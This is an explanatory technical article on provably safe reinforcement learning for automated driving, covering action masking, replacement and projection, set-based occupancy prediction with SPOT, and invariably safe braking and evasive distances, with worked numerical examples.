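# Provably safe reinforcement learning for road driving: action projection and invariably safe braking sets

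## Why a learned driving policy needs a safety layer

Provably safe reinforcement learning pairs a controller learned by trial and error with a mathematical check on each of its actions. On the road, the check calculates where an action could take the car over the next few seconds and where the surrounding traffic could be in that time. It allows the action only if the car and the traffic cannot collide. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) reserve the name for methods whose guarantee holds both during and after training. Their literature search found 620 papers, of which 47 qualified.

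Two of these methods matter most for what follows. Hanna Krasowski, Yinqiang Zhang and Matthias Althoff published the first in 2022 for city junctions, and Krasowski (2024) reprints it in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*. It uses masking, which removes the unsafe maneuvers from a set of 63 discrete ones before the learned controller picks. The method relies on *invariably safe braking sets*, roughly the positions and speeds from which a car can always still brake in time. The second method, which Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) present in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, uses projection. The controller can output any value from a continuous range, and projection moves an unsafe value to the nearest safe one, which they compute with sets known as polynomial zonotopes.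 Later work, such as *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), combines projection with a backup plan that ends in a safe state.

### Learning to drive from rewards

An automated car, the *ego vehicle*, approaches a junction where it has to turn left. About every 0.4 seconds, a program reads the *state*, which includes the car's speed and position, the distances and speeds of nearby vehicles, and the distance to the junction. It then outputs an *action*, for instance to stay in the lane, turn left at the junction and accelerate at 2 m/s². After the car and the traffic have moved, the program receives a new state and a number called the *reward*. In Krasowski's setup, the reward was +50 for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision and −10 for running out of time, plus small amounts for progress along the way.

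The function from state to action is the *policy* (researchers also say *agent*), in current work usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the expected sum of rewards,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right],$$

where π is the policy, r_t the reward at step t, and γ a discount factor a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

Nobody tells the network which action is right. It starts with random weights, so the car at first drives more or less at random, and training reinforces whatever happened to bring high rewards. The algorithm keeps mixing in random actions as training continues, because it can discover a better maneuver only if the car tries it. This *exploration* makes reinforcement learning flexible but also unsafe, because the −50 penalty for a crash has no effect on the network until a car has crashed. Krasowski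 notes that random exploration inherently contradicts a safety guarantee, which is why developers still train such policies mainly in simulation.

### What a crash penalty buys

The obvious remedy is to penalize collisions in the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists collision penalties among the usual ways to express safety in lane changing and overtaking. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), developers of earlier city-driving policies varied the penalty, measured the collision rate and the time to reach the goal, and picked a suitable compromise.

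Two invented policies illustrate this compromise under Krasowski's rewards, leaving out the small progress terms. A bold policy completes 75 trips in 100, times out on 23 and crashes on 2, for an average of 34.2 points per trip. A timid one completes 50, times out on 50 and never crashes, for an average of 20. Training therefore favors the bold policy. A crash penalty above 760 would reverse the order. But even with a penalty of 1,000, a policy that completed as many trips as the bold one and crashed once in a thousand would average about 34 points and again beat the timid one. Accepting an extra crash probability p raises the average whenever it gains more than p·P points elsewhere, where P is the crash penalty. Raising P shrinks the extra crash probability that can still raise the average. Whether some finite P shrinks it to exactly zero depends on the car and the traffic, and the reward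 function doesn't prove it either way.

*Constrained reinforcement learning* removes crashes from the reward and instead maximizes J(π) subject to a limit d on the expected number of crashes per trip. The designer then doesn't have to guess how to weigh crashes against travel time. But the limit applies to an average, so with d = 0.001, a policy that crashes on one trip in a thousand satisfies it. Setting d to zero doesn't guarantee safety either, because the algorithm can only estimate the average from sampled trips, and the estimate can be zero because a dangerous situation never came up in them. Krasowski writes that both approaches achieve safety "in expectation only", with no guarantee for states the policy did not encounter in training.

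Yun and colleagues compared these approaches on a task designed to set reward against safety. A simulated vehicle earns reward for following a winding path that swings 2.5 m to either side, but the safety limit is 1.8 m, so following the path closely means crossing the limit. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 episodes with each trained policy. With a low penalty, 1.8% of episodes stayed within the limits. Two standard constrained algorithms reached 30% and 64%, but their results varied widely between training runs. With a high penalty, all 10,000 episodes were safe, but the vehicle strayed further from its path than it needed to, with a typical error of 1.11 m. A policy trained with a projection layer was also safe in every episode, with a typical error of 0.53 m. Failures are less frequent in ordinary driving. In recorded city traffic, Krasowski's unprotected agents collided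 in 1.4% to 7.2% of scenarios.

The high-penalty policy stayed safe in all 10,000 episodes without a safety layer, but that record doesn't prove it can do without one. Even if the episodes were independent, a policy that fails an average of 3 times in 10,000 would have about a one in twenty chance of producing the same record. A high penalty also didn't prevent every violation when Yun and colleagues tried it on a simulated drone flying loops under a ceiling, although 99.9% of episodes were safe and the worst overshoot was only 4 mm.

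### A checker between the policy and the car

Krasowski explains that proving a trained network safe before it drives is infeasible for many driving tasks, because someone would have to determine every traffic situation that could occur, verify the network for all of them, and start over after each update. A *safety layer* only has to check actions in the current situation. It sits between the policy and the car, takes the current state s and a candidate action a, and evaluates a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if it can verify the action as safe and 0 otherwise. Other names for it are shield, safeguard and safety filter.

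The safety check must look more than one instant ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, while nothing is visibly wrong yet. So φ accepts an action only if every state it could lead to is free of collision and has at least one verified action available. The guarantee then follows by induction, because a car that starts in a verified state has a verified action available, and taking it leads to another verified state.

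This argument does not depend on the quality of the policy, which may be excellent, half-trained or broken. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the policy as a black box, and Kochdumper and colleagues note that their shield works with any unsafe controller, learned or not. Training a policy with a safety layer does not make the policy itself safe. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from their trained drone policy, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%.

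The argument needs a model of the car and its surroundings that covers everything relevant to safety. Krasowski and colleagues write that provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable without one. For traffic, the model usually includes the assumption that other drivers follow certain rules.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Safety layers differ in how they handle an unsafe action. Suppose a truck may cross the junction ahead and the policy outputs an acceleration of 3 m/s². The layer can verify as safe any acceleration from −8 m/s² (full braking) to 1 m/s², a range that lets the truck go first.

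*Action masking* restricts the policy to actions that the safety layer has already verified as safe. For example, suppose the policy can choose accelerations of −4, 0, 1 and 3 m/s², with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and only 3 m/s² fails verification. The mask sets the probability of 3 m/s² to zero and scales the others up to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The layer must therefore compute the whole set of safe actions at every step, which is manageable for a short list of actions but hard for a continuous range of accelerations and steering angles.

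*Action replacement* lets the policy output an acceleration of 3 m/s² but carries out a verified action instead. The substitute can be a random draw from the safe range or a prepared emergency maneuver, such as braking at −8 m/s². Because only one verified action is needed, a prepared maneuver can be used when there is no time to compute the whole safe set. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that the substitute can be very far from the original action, and that a car that brakes hard whenever its policy outputs too high a speed may never complete its trip.

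*Action projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write it as an optimization problem, here in the notation used above:

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \tfrac12\lVert \hat a-a\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(s,\hat a)=1 .$$

At the junction, the layer replaces the requested 3 m/s² with 1 m/s², the closest safe acceleration. It would leave an output of 0.5 m/s² unchanged. When steering is included, "closest" refers to distance in a plane of acceleration and steering, and the layer has to find the closest safe action again at each step. Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe actions form a convex set, one without gaps or dents. If the car could also clear the junction ahead of the truck by accelerating at 5 m/s² or more, the safe range would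 have a gap between 1 and 5 m/s². The requested 3 m/s² would then be 2 m/s² from both edges, so there would be no single closest action.

### Which way to be wrong

Many safety layers evaluate φ by computing *reachable sets*. A reachable set contains all states a system can get to, given its possible starting states, inputs and disturbances. For example, a car that drives at 10 m/s and can speed up or slow down by at most 8 m/s² will be between 6 and 14 m further on after one second. The exact set is rarely practical to compute with curved lanes, measurement errors and a dozen vehicles, so the layer computes a simpler one. Whether the safety check is reliable then depends on whether the simpler set includes states the system can't reach or leaves out states it can.

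An *over-approximation*, such as 5 to 15 m, is guaranteed to contain the true set. By keeping clear of it, the ego vehicle gives up a meter of usable road at each end. An *under-approximation* is guaranteed to lie inside the true set, as 7 to 13 m does. A safety layer that predicted traffic this way would approve a plan that puts the ego vehicle at 13.5 m, where the other car can be. The layer therefore has to over-approximate the motion of traffic, and also that of the ego vehicle, since disturbances push it off its plan.

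For safe actions the direction flips. If in truth anything up to 1.3 m/s² is safe, a layer that stops at 1 refuses some harmless actions, while a layer that stops at 1.5 will sooner or later wave through a 1.4. Krasowski and colleagues write the requirement as

$$\mathbb{A}_\varphi(s)\subseteq\mathbb{A}_s(s)\subseteq\mathbb{A},$$

which puts the verified actions inside the truly safe ones, and those inside the set of all actions. The two directions belong together, because the more road the layer sets aside for others, the fewer actions it has left to verify for the ego vehicle. Designers often trim the safe set further, to a convex piece of it, because closest points are then unique and quick to find.

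This caution reduces mobility. A layer can satisfy every requirement above and still verify only standing still as safe. Krasowski gives a standstill at an urban intersection as an example of the trivial safety that a specification must be tight enough to avoid.

### Where safety layers came from

This arrangement predates deep learning. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) described a way to introduce new control software safely while the controlled system keeps running, and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes the Simplex principle as switching between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one, so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. When the high-performance controller is a neural network, Kochdumper and colleagues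 classify this as action replacement.

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) applied reachable sets to road traffic. Because each traffic situation is unique, the method verifies safety during the drive. It predicts all the places that the automated car and the other road users could occupy, and requires that the car's places never overlap with those of the others. Althoff and Dolan tested the method with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. The guarantee holds only if the actual uncertainties and behaviors stay within those modeled, and the later methods share this condition.

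Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the word "shield" to reinforcement learning in a 2017 preprint, published in 2018. They adopted an earlier idea from Roderick Bloem and others, which was to construct a safety monitor automatically from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements with "always" and "until". They placed the shield either before the learner, where it lists safe actions, or after it, where it corrects unsafe ones. To build the shield, they treat control as a game against the environment and compute in advance all the states from which the system can avoid losing. Krasowski and colleagues note that the effort of this construction grows exponentially with the number of discrete states. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so the driving methods compute with whole regions of road instead, starting with those that other vehicles could occupy.

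## Predicting every place other vehicles could be

A car in the next lane is driving at 50 km/h. If it keeps its speed, it will travel 27.8 m in the next two seconds. If its driver brakes as hard as a dry road allows, it will stop after about 12 m. A safety layer that checks a lane change against only the more likely of these outcomes may approve a plan that ends in a crash. *Set-based prediction* computes, for every moment of the plan, every point of the road that the car could cover at that moment. This region is the car's *occupancy set*, and the ego vehicle must stay clear of it.

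*SPOT* (Koschi and Althoff, 2017) is an open-source program that predicts every place other vehicles could be. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff) uses SPOT to decide which highway maneuvers a learned policy may choose from. The 2017 version covers only vehicles that the sensors can see. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extends the method to pedestrians and hidden road users.

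### From measurements to occupancy sets

SPOT takes in the measured state of each vehicle, a map of the lanes and a list of assumptions about how vehicles move. Because sensors are imprecise, the measured state consists of ranges. If a speed is measured as 13.8 to 14.0 m/s, for example, the prediction must cover every speed in that range. The map consists of *lanelets*, short road segments that each have a left edge, a right edge and links to the segments ahead, behind and alongside. SPOT follows these links to find every route open to a vehicle. The assumptions set limits such as top speed and maximum braking.

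The output is a series of polygons for successive time intervals, for instance six half-second intervals for a 3 s prediction. Each polygon covers everywhere the vehicle could be at any time during its interval, because snapshots at single moments could miss a crash. Suppose two cars, each 4.8 m long, drive straight at each other at 15 m/s, and one snapshot shows their front bumpers 2 m apart. Half a second later they have covered 15 m between them, so the next snapshot would show them already past each other, with a gap of 3.4 m between their rear bumpers.

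But long intervals make the polygons larger, so a harmless plan may fail the check. Althoff and Magdici (2016), in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, recommend starting with half-second intervals and halving any interval in which the sets of two vehicles overlap.

### Three simple models in place of an exact one

A single model that obeyed all the assumptions would have to switch equations whenever the car reached its top speed or stopped, and Althoff and Magdici found such a model too slow to use while driving. SPOT therefore combines *abstractions*, which are simpler models that allow every movement the real car can make and some that it can't.

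The *acceleration model* treats the vehicle as a point that can accelerate in any direction, up to a limit a_max. If it starts at position p₀ with velocity v₀, its position at time t is

$$p(t)=p_0+v_0t+\int_0^t (t-\tau)\,a(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The integral can never be longer than ½·a_max·t², whatever the driver does with the pedals and the steering wheel. The vehicle must therefore be inside a circle around the point it would have reached at constant velocity, with radius

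$$r(t)=\tfrac12\,a_{\max}\,t^2 .$$

Koschi and Althoff set a_max to 8 m/s², roughly what tires can deliver on a good dry road. The radius grows with the square of time, so it is 0.64 m after 0.4 s, 4 m after 1 s and 16 m after 2 s. Measurement errors add to this; for example, an uncertainty of 0.1 m/s in the measured speed adds 0.2 m each way after 2 s. To cover a whole time interval, SPOT draws a hexagon around the circles at the interval's start and end, then enlarges it by half the vehicle's length and width.

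The *lane model* assumes that the vehicle stays on the road, doesn't reverse, stops accelerating at a top speed somewhat above the speed limit, and has limited engine power. The vehicle can be anywhere across the width of its own lane or a neighboring lane that it may enter. Drivers cut corners, so a prediction along the center line could fall short in a bend. In a 90-degree bend with a radius of 20 m along the center of a lane 3.5 m wide, the inner edge is 2.7 m shorter than the center line. Althoff and Magdici therefore measure progress along the inner edge. Where the road bends the other way, their model jumps straight across to the new inner edge, which no car can do, but this error only makes the occupancy set larger.

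The table shows how the lane model narrows the range of positions allowed by the acceleration model for a car that starts at 50 km/h on a straight road with a 50 km/h speed limit. It gives the distance of the car's center from its starting point. The calculation includes the 20% allowance for speeding that Koschi and Althoff use but leaves out the limit on engine power.

| Time | Acceleration model alone | With top speed and no reversing |
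|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 4.9 to 6.2 m | 4.9 to 6.2 m |
| 1 s | 9.9 to 17.9 m | 9.9 to 16.2 m |
| 2 s | 11.8 to 43.8 m | 12.1 to 32.9 m |
| 3 s | 5.7 to 77.7 m | 12.1 to 49.5 m |

After 3 s, the circle contains points behind the place where the car would have stopped, and it could get there only by reversing.

Traffic law requires a driver who changes lanes to leave the vehicle behind enough distance to brake. SPOT's *safe-distance model* therefore removes a stretch of the ego vehicle's lane from the occupancy sets of vehicles in neighboring lanes. Without it, the prediction would always allow a car in the next lane to move right in front of the ego vehicle, and many ordinary plans would fail. Removing too much would hide places where a car may lawfully drive, so Koschi and Althoff err toward a shorter stretch by calculating the distance with a reaction time of 0.3 s, although human drivers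 need about 1 s.

SPOT then combines the three results:

$$O(t)=\bigl(O_{\text{acc}}(t)\cap O_{\text{lane}}(t)\bigr)\setminus O_{\text{safe}}(t).$$

The combined set still contains the point p where a law-abiding vehicle is at time t. The acceleration model covers everything the vehicle can physically do, so p is in O_acc. The lane model covers everything it can do while keeping to the lane rules, so p is also in O_lane, and so in their overlap. O_safe contains only points that the vehicle may not lawfully occupy, so subtracting it doesn't remove p. The combined set can also contain points that no car could reach. A point may be in O_acc only because that model ignores the speed limit, and in O_lane only because that model ignores how long it takes to swerve.

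This argument proves that the set contains the vehicle if the assumptions hold, and Althoff and Magdici checked the assumptions against real traffic. They used recordings of 1,074 vehicles on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles and predicted each vehicle's occupancy for the next 2 s. This test predates the safe-distance model and used a higher acceleration limit of 10 m/s². No vehicle left its predicted set. The recordings cover only freeway traffic in the morning rush hour, so they don't test turns at city junctions. To find out whether the sets were needlessly large, Althoff and Magdici also simulated a BMW 320i in detail with many combinations of steering, braking and accelerating. The simulated car could get close to the borders of the predicted sets.

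### How long predictions fill the road

Suppose cars in the neighboring lane follow one another at 50 km/h with their centers 40 m apart, and the ego vehicle wants to merge into one of the gaps, which are about 35 m long. By the figures in the table, each car's occupancy set after 2 s is about 26 m long, including the length of the car, which leaves 14 m of free road between two sets. After 3 s, each set is about 42 m long and overlaps with the next one, so no plan that ends in this lane after 3 s can pass the check, even if the cars actually keep their gaps.

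In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff warn that such sets can eventually block the whole drivable area. Their framework plans far ahead based on likely behavior but verifies only the first part of the plan, together with a maneuver that would bring the car to a safe state from there. With each new measurement, the framework replaces the old, large sets with small ones that start from the vehicles' current positions, so a long plan that fails verification now may pass a moment later.

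### The assumptions and the drivers who break them

Pek and Althoff (2018), in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, use SPOT with six assumptions about other vehicles:

- The maximum acceleration of each vehicle is known and is at least as high as that of the ego vehicle.
- Vehicles keep a safe distance, as traffic rules require.
- Vehicles stop accelerating once they reach a set top speed.
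- Vehicles do not drive backward in a lane.
- Vehicles change only into lanes with the same driving direction.
- A vehicle does not accelerate while another one is overtaking it.

The limit on acceleration comes from physics, but most of the other assumptions come from traffic law, which drivers can break. SPOT therefore checks each vehicle's measurements against these assumptions. If a vehicle violates one, SPOT loosens that assumption for that vehicle only.

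For example, suppose a car drives at 70 km/h where the limit is 50. The prediction had allowed for at most 1.2 times the limit, or 60 km/h. In Koschi and Althoff's 2020 version, the factor rises to the measured 1.4 plus a margin of 0.1, so the prediction now includes speeds up to 75 km/h. If a car drives backward at more than 1 m/s, the prediction includes reversing; slower readings are treated as noise. If a car leaves the road, the lane model and the models that depend on it no longer apply to that car, which leaves only the acceleration model. A car that starts to cut in too closely needs no special rule, because SPOT predicts its movements in the new lane as soon as it enters.

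Loosening an assumption can only enlarge an occupancy set, since every movement that was possible before is still possible. But the method does this only after a road user has violated the assumption. The prediction leaves out a swerve into the oncoming lane until a driver makes one, and by the time the sensors detect it, a collision may be unavoidable. The method therefore offers *legal safety*, which means that the ego vehicle never causes a collision as long as other road users keep to the assumed traffic rules.

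In March 2019, Koschi and Althoff ran the prediction in a BMW on four drives along a 17 km route near Munich. For motorized vehicles, the program had to loosen the speed assumption in 0.21% of cases, the ban on reversing in 2.01% and the restriction to the road in 2.27%. Most of these apparent violations came from measurement errors or an incomplete map, although some drivers did break the rules.

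Gaps in the map could also leave the ego vehicle without a safe plan. In one situation, the program had no information that an oncoming car had to give way, so the car's occupancy set extended across the ego vehicle's lane. The map also had no lane for a cyclist riding next to the ego vehicle, so the program predicted the cyclist's occupancy using only the acceleration model. The planner found no new safe trajectory.

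### Simpler predictions

Predicting only the most likely movements of other vehicles leaves much more of the road free and is useful for planning far ahead. But it can't guarantee safety because, as Krasowski, Wang and Althoff point out, collisions can still happen when other drivers deviate from the prediction. Adding probabilities doesn't fully solve this problem, since a program that simulates a thousand possible futures without finding a collision may have missed the one in which the car ahead brakes and swerves.

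Another option is to plan for the worst case in the lane by assuming that every vehicle ahead of the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can. This is much simpler than computing a set, and it works well for braking because harder braking by the vehicle ahead is always worse for the one behind, so the extreme case covers all the milder ones. Steering has no single worst case, because a gentle swerve by another car may be more dangerous than a sharp one, depending on where the ego vehicle is.

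Wang and Althoff (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, compared the lane-based worst case with set-based prediction in a highway scenario. At 0.4 s, the ego vehicle was safe under both predictions. At 1 s, a car from another lane had started to change lanes, keeping a safe distance and breaking no rule. The lane-based prediction did not include this movement, but the occupancy set contained the car's actual position.

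Wang and Althoff also tested an existing safety layer that relies on the lane-based prediction, using random actions and planning horizons from 0.04 to 4 s. The ego vehicle caused a collision or left the road more often as the horizon grew. With their own set-based layer, this never happened at any horizon they tested. The two layers differ in more than their predictions, so the lane-based assumption may not explain the whole difference. The result for the set-based layer also excludes collisions that they attribute to other vehicles, which ended 11.5% of the scenarios in their main test of that layer with random actions.

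### Smaller sets, with and without the guarantee

Excluding more movements that are physically impossible or illegal makes the sets smaller and preserves the guarantee under the stated assumptions. Koschi and Althoff's 2020 version removes the areas beside a car that its turning circle prevents it from reaching, which helps most at low speed. If the map includes right of way, the program also removes the parts of a junction that a vehicle could reach only by ignoring someone else's priority.

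*Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, by Koschi and Althoff, accounts for how vehicles influence each other. Separate predictions for each vehicle include impossible movements, such as a car driving through a stationary one. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to make driving decisions and set-based prediction to verify them. Its guarantee covers all behavior consistent with the assumed traffic rules.

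Other recent methods make the prediction smaller or faster but no longer cover every possible movement. In *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes*, Carrizosa-Rendon, Zhou and colleagues (2025) estimate how a vehicle has been accelerating and steering from its last five measurements, taken 0.2 s apart. They add a small margin and predict only movements within that range. For a car that has been driving steadily, the predicted set of positions is much smaller than one that includes full braking. But if the driver then brakes hard, the car can leave the set. The method enlarges the set somewhat so that it still contains the vehicle for a short time after a change in behavior, and relies on frequent updates after that.

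*Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (Das and Ornik, 2026) considers vehicles whose exact response to steering and acceleration is unknown. Computing one reachable set for all possible responses is slow, and a planner often needs only the farthest distance a vehicle can move toward the ego vehicle. The method picks a single response that takes the vehicle nearly as far as possible in that direction and computes the set for that response alone, which is about three times faster.

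In a simulation of a small-scale vehicle, the result fell up to 4.8% short of the full set in the reported directions, for example 1.72 m instead of 1.81 m. The full set is an over-approximation, so the true maximum is between the two figures. A planner that relied on the shorter distance could therefore send the ego vehicle to a place the other vehicle can reach.

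## Safe distances and invariably safe braking sets

A plan can stay clear of every occupancy set for 3 s and still end with the ego vehicle driving at 80 km/h a few meters behind a stationary truck, when it can no longer avoid a collision. A longer planning horizon only postpones this problem. A safety layer therefore has to check whether the car can stay collision-free indefinitely from the plan's end state. Pek and Althoff define the set of states that allow this, the *invariably safe set*, and show how to compute a large part of it in under a millisecond.

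### Working backward from a standstill

Their definition is recursive: a state is safe if a collision-free trajectory leads from it to another safe state. To write this down, let F_t be the set of all states in which the ego vehicle does not touch any occupancy set at time t. The invariably safe set at time t is then

$$S_t=\{x\in F_t \mid \chi(\tau,x,\Phi)\in F_\tau\ \text{for all}\ \tau>t\},$$

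where Φ is a rule for steering and braking, and χ(τ, x, Φ) is the state that the car reaches at time τ if it starts in x and follows Φ.

The recursion needs a starting point, since otherwise each state would count as safe only because the next one does. Pek and Althoff base it on traffic law. The ego vehicle may stop behind a stopped vehicle and stay there for as long as necessary. While stationary, it can't run into anything, and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, obliges the drivers behind it to keep enough distance to avoid hitting it.

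The other safe states follow by induction, backward in time. Let S(0) be the set of standstill states behind the vehicle ahead at a time τ when that vehicle has stopped. The time before τ consists of short steps of length ε, and for each step k

$$S(k)=R\bigl(\varepsilon,\,O_k,\,S(k-1)\bigr).$$

Here R is the set of states from which the car can get into S(k−1) within ε without touching O_k, the occupancy sets during that step. From any state in S(1), the car can stop and stay stopped, so S(1) is invariably safe. If S(k) is invariably safe, so is S(k+1), because the car can get from any state in S(k+1) into S(k) without a collision.

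For example, suppose the ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² and each step lasts 0.1 s. One step before stopping, it can be moving at 0.8 m/s if it has 4 cm of free road left. Ten steps before stopping, it can be moving at 8 m/s if it has 4 m left.

Nobody knows in advance when the vehicle ahead will stop, so *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) considers the worst case, in which that vehicle immediately brakes as hard as it can. If it drives on instead, the ego vehicle has more room. The method also places an imaginary stationary obstacle at the edge of the sensors' view to account for their limited range.

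### Inevitable collisions and invariant sets

An earlier robotics paper, *Inevitable collision states*, by Fraichard and Asama, instead defines the unsafe states, as those from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle no matter which trajectory it follows. From any other state, at least one trajectory avoids collision forever, so that state is invariably safe. The two definitions lead to different computations, because a program can show that a state is safe by finding one such trajectory but must rule out every trajectory to show that a collision is inevitable.

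Pek illustrates this with a car that approaches a stationary traffic jam at 10 m/s from 40 m away. Checking all the car's trajectories is intractable, so he checks only braking maneuvers. This is conservative, because it can classify a collision as unavoidable when the car could still swerve around the jam. Moving traffic is harder to handle. Pek and Althoff note that most methods of this type can consider only a single predicted trajectory for each road user if they have to run during the drive.

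*Controlled invariant sets* are closer to what a safety layer needs. From every state in such a set, at least one trajectory keeps the system inside the set forever. For a drone, the set can consist of circles it can fly indefinitely. But the classical definition usually leaves out moving obstacles, and including them requires knowing where they could be at all future times. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that ensuring safety forever is impossible in general, although its method achieves this in two special cases.

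Pek and Althoff use traffic law to avoid the problem. Once the ego vehicle has stopped in a permitted place, they need no further predictions, because a driver who then hits it is at fault. "Invariably safe" therefore depends on the same condition as legal safety.

### How much road braking takes

Even with the standstill as a starting point, the backward computation is too slow to run while driving. For a car that follows another one, a formula can replace it. Suppose the vehicle ahead, the *leader*, drives at speed v_lead and brakes at a_lead until it stops. This takes v_lead/a_lead seconds at an average of half the initial speed, so the leader covers v_lead²/2a_lead. The ego vehicle drives on at speed v during its reaction time δ and then brakes at a, covering δv + v²/2a in total. To stop behind the leader, it needs an initial gap at least as large as the difference:

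$$d_{\text{safe}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2a_{\text{lead}}}+\delta v\right).$$

If the ego vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h behind a car at 30 km/h, both brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.3 s, the ego vehicle travels 4.2 m before it starts braking and 12.1 m while braking. The leader travels 4.3 m while braking, so the safe distance is about 11.9 m. Behind a stopped car, the safe distance is about 16.2 m.

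The *invariably safe braking set* contains every combination of position and speed that keeps the ego vehicle at least the safe distance behind the leader and within the speed limit. At the end of a plan, the leader's position and speed come from the prediction, so the distance is measured from the rear end of the leader's occupancy set. A leader driving at 50 km/h can stop in 1.7 s, so if the plan is longer than that, the ego vehicle has to leave as much room as it would behind a stationary car.

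Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, proved which distances are safe using Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. They set the reaction time to zero and distinguished three cases by where the ego vehicle would stop. If it would stop short of the current position of the car ahead, it can't hit that car. If it would stop at or beyond the point where the car ahead would stop, the cars collide. If it would stop between these two points, whether they collide depends on how both cars move while braking.

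Rizaldi and colleagues also applied their checkers to 3.9 million recorded data points from US Highway 101. With exact arithmetic, 99.74% of them satisfied the rule. When the checker allowed for the largest measurement error they tried, it could confirm only 90.92% as safe. These shares assume zero reaction time and would be lower for human drivers, but the braking distances themselves are compatible with dense traffic.

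### When the ego vehicle has better brakes

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision that happens while they are still braking. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the leader drives at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², with no reaction time. Both cars need 25 m to stop, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But at that distance the ego vehicle would hit the leader immediately, because it is driving 10 m/s faster.

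To find the distance that is really needed, consider how far the ego vehicle gains on the leader in t seconds:

$$\left(20t-4t^2\right)-\left(10t-t^2\right)=10t-3t^2 .$$

This is largest after 1.67 s, when both cars are moving at 6.7 m/s, and comes to about 8.3 m. After that, the ego vehicle is the slower of the two and the gap grows again. In general, if the ego vehicle is faster, brakes harder and would stop sooner, it needs a gap larger than

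$$\frac{(v-v_{\text{lead}})^2}{2(a-a_{\text{lead}})} .$$

Rizaldi and colleagues prove that this distance is never smaller than the one from the simple formula, so if a layer used the simple formula here, any resulting error would make its safe distance too short.

Pek avoids the second formula by assuming that other vehicles can brake at least as hard as the ego vehicle, so the leader loses speed at least as quickly. If the ego vehicle is faster at the start, it remains faster and the gap shrinks until the ego vehicle stops. If the leader is faster at the start, the gap may grow at first, but once the ego vehicle is faster, the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the beginning or the end, so it's enough to compare where the cars start and where they stop.

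Overstating the leader's braking is safe, since a gap that is long enough for the hardest braking is also long enough for milder braking, but it requires a larger gap. In the example, assuming 8 m/s² for the leader instead of the true 2 m/s² raises the required gap from 8.3 m to 18.8 m.

Understating the leader's maximum braking is dangerous. If the leader at 30 km/h in the earlier example can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in almost 0.9 m less than the formula assumes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, write that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but that this limit probably does not hold for every car on public roads. Owners can fit better brakes or tires, for example. Overstating the ego vehicle's braking is also dangerous, so the layer must not assume more than the car can deliver, for instance on a wet road.

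### Swerving, bends and speed limits

Sometimes a car that is too close to stop can still change lanes. Pek, Zahn and Althoff, in *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles*, calculate how much distance this takes. If the ego vehicle has to move sideways by d_lat and can accelerate sideways at a_lat, the swerve takes

$$t_{\text{eva}}=\sqrt{\frac{2d_{\text{lat}}}{a_{\text{lat}}}}+\delta_{\text{steer}},$$

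where δ_steer is the reaction time of the steering. During this time the ego vehicle keeps its speed and the leader brakes as hard as it can. The *evasive distance* is the distance that the ego vehicle covers in that time minus the distance that the leader covers.

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, but the time a swerve takes doesn't depend on speed, so at high speeds swerving takes less road than braking. Above about 44 km/h, the ego vehicle needs less distance to move 3.75 m sideways around a stationary obstacle than to stop, given a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² and a steering delay of 0.1 s. With a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the swerve is shorter only above about 80 km/h.

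The next lane must also be free. Pek and Althoff count a state as safe by swerving only if, at every moment of the swerve, the ego vehicle would be in the braking set of the lane it is moving into. The swerve then ends in a state from which the vehicle can brake to a standstill, as the recursive definition requires. The method can also require a safe distance to the vehicle behind in that lane, so that the ego vehicle doesn't cut in too closely.

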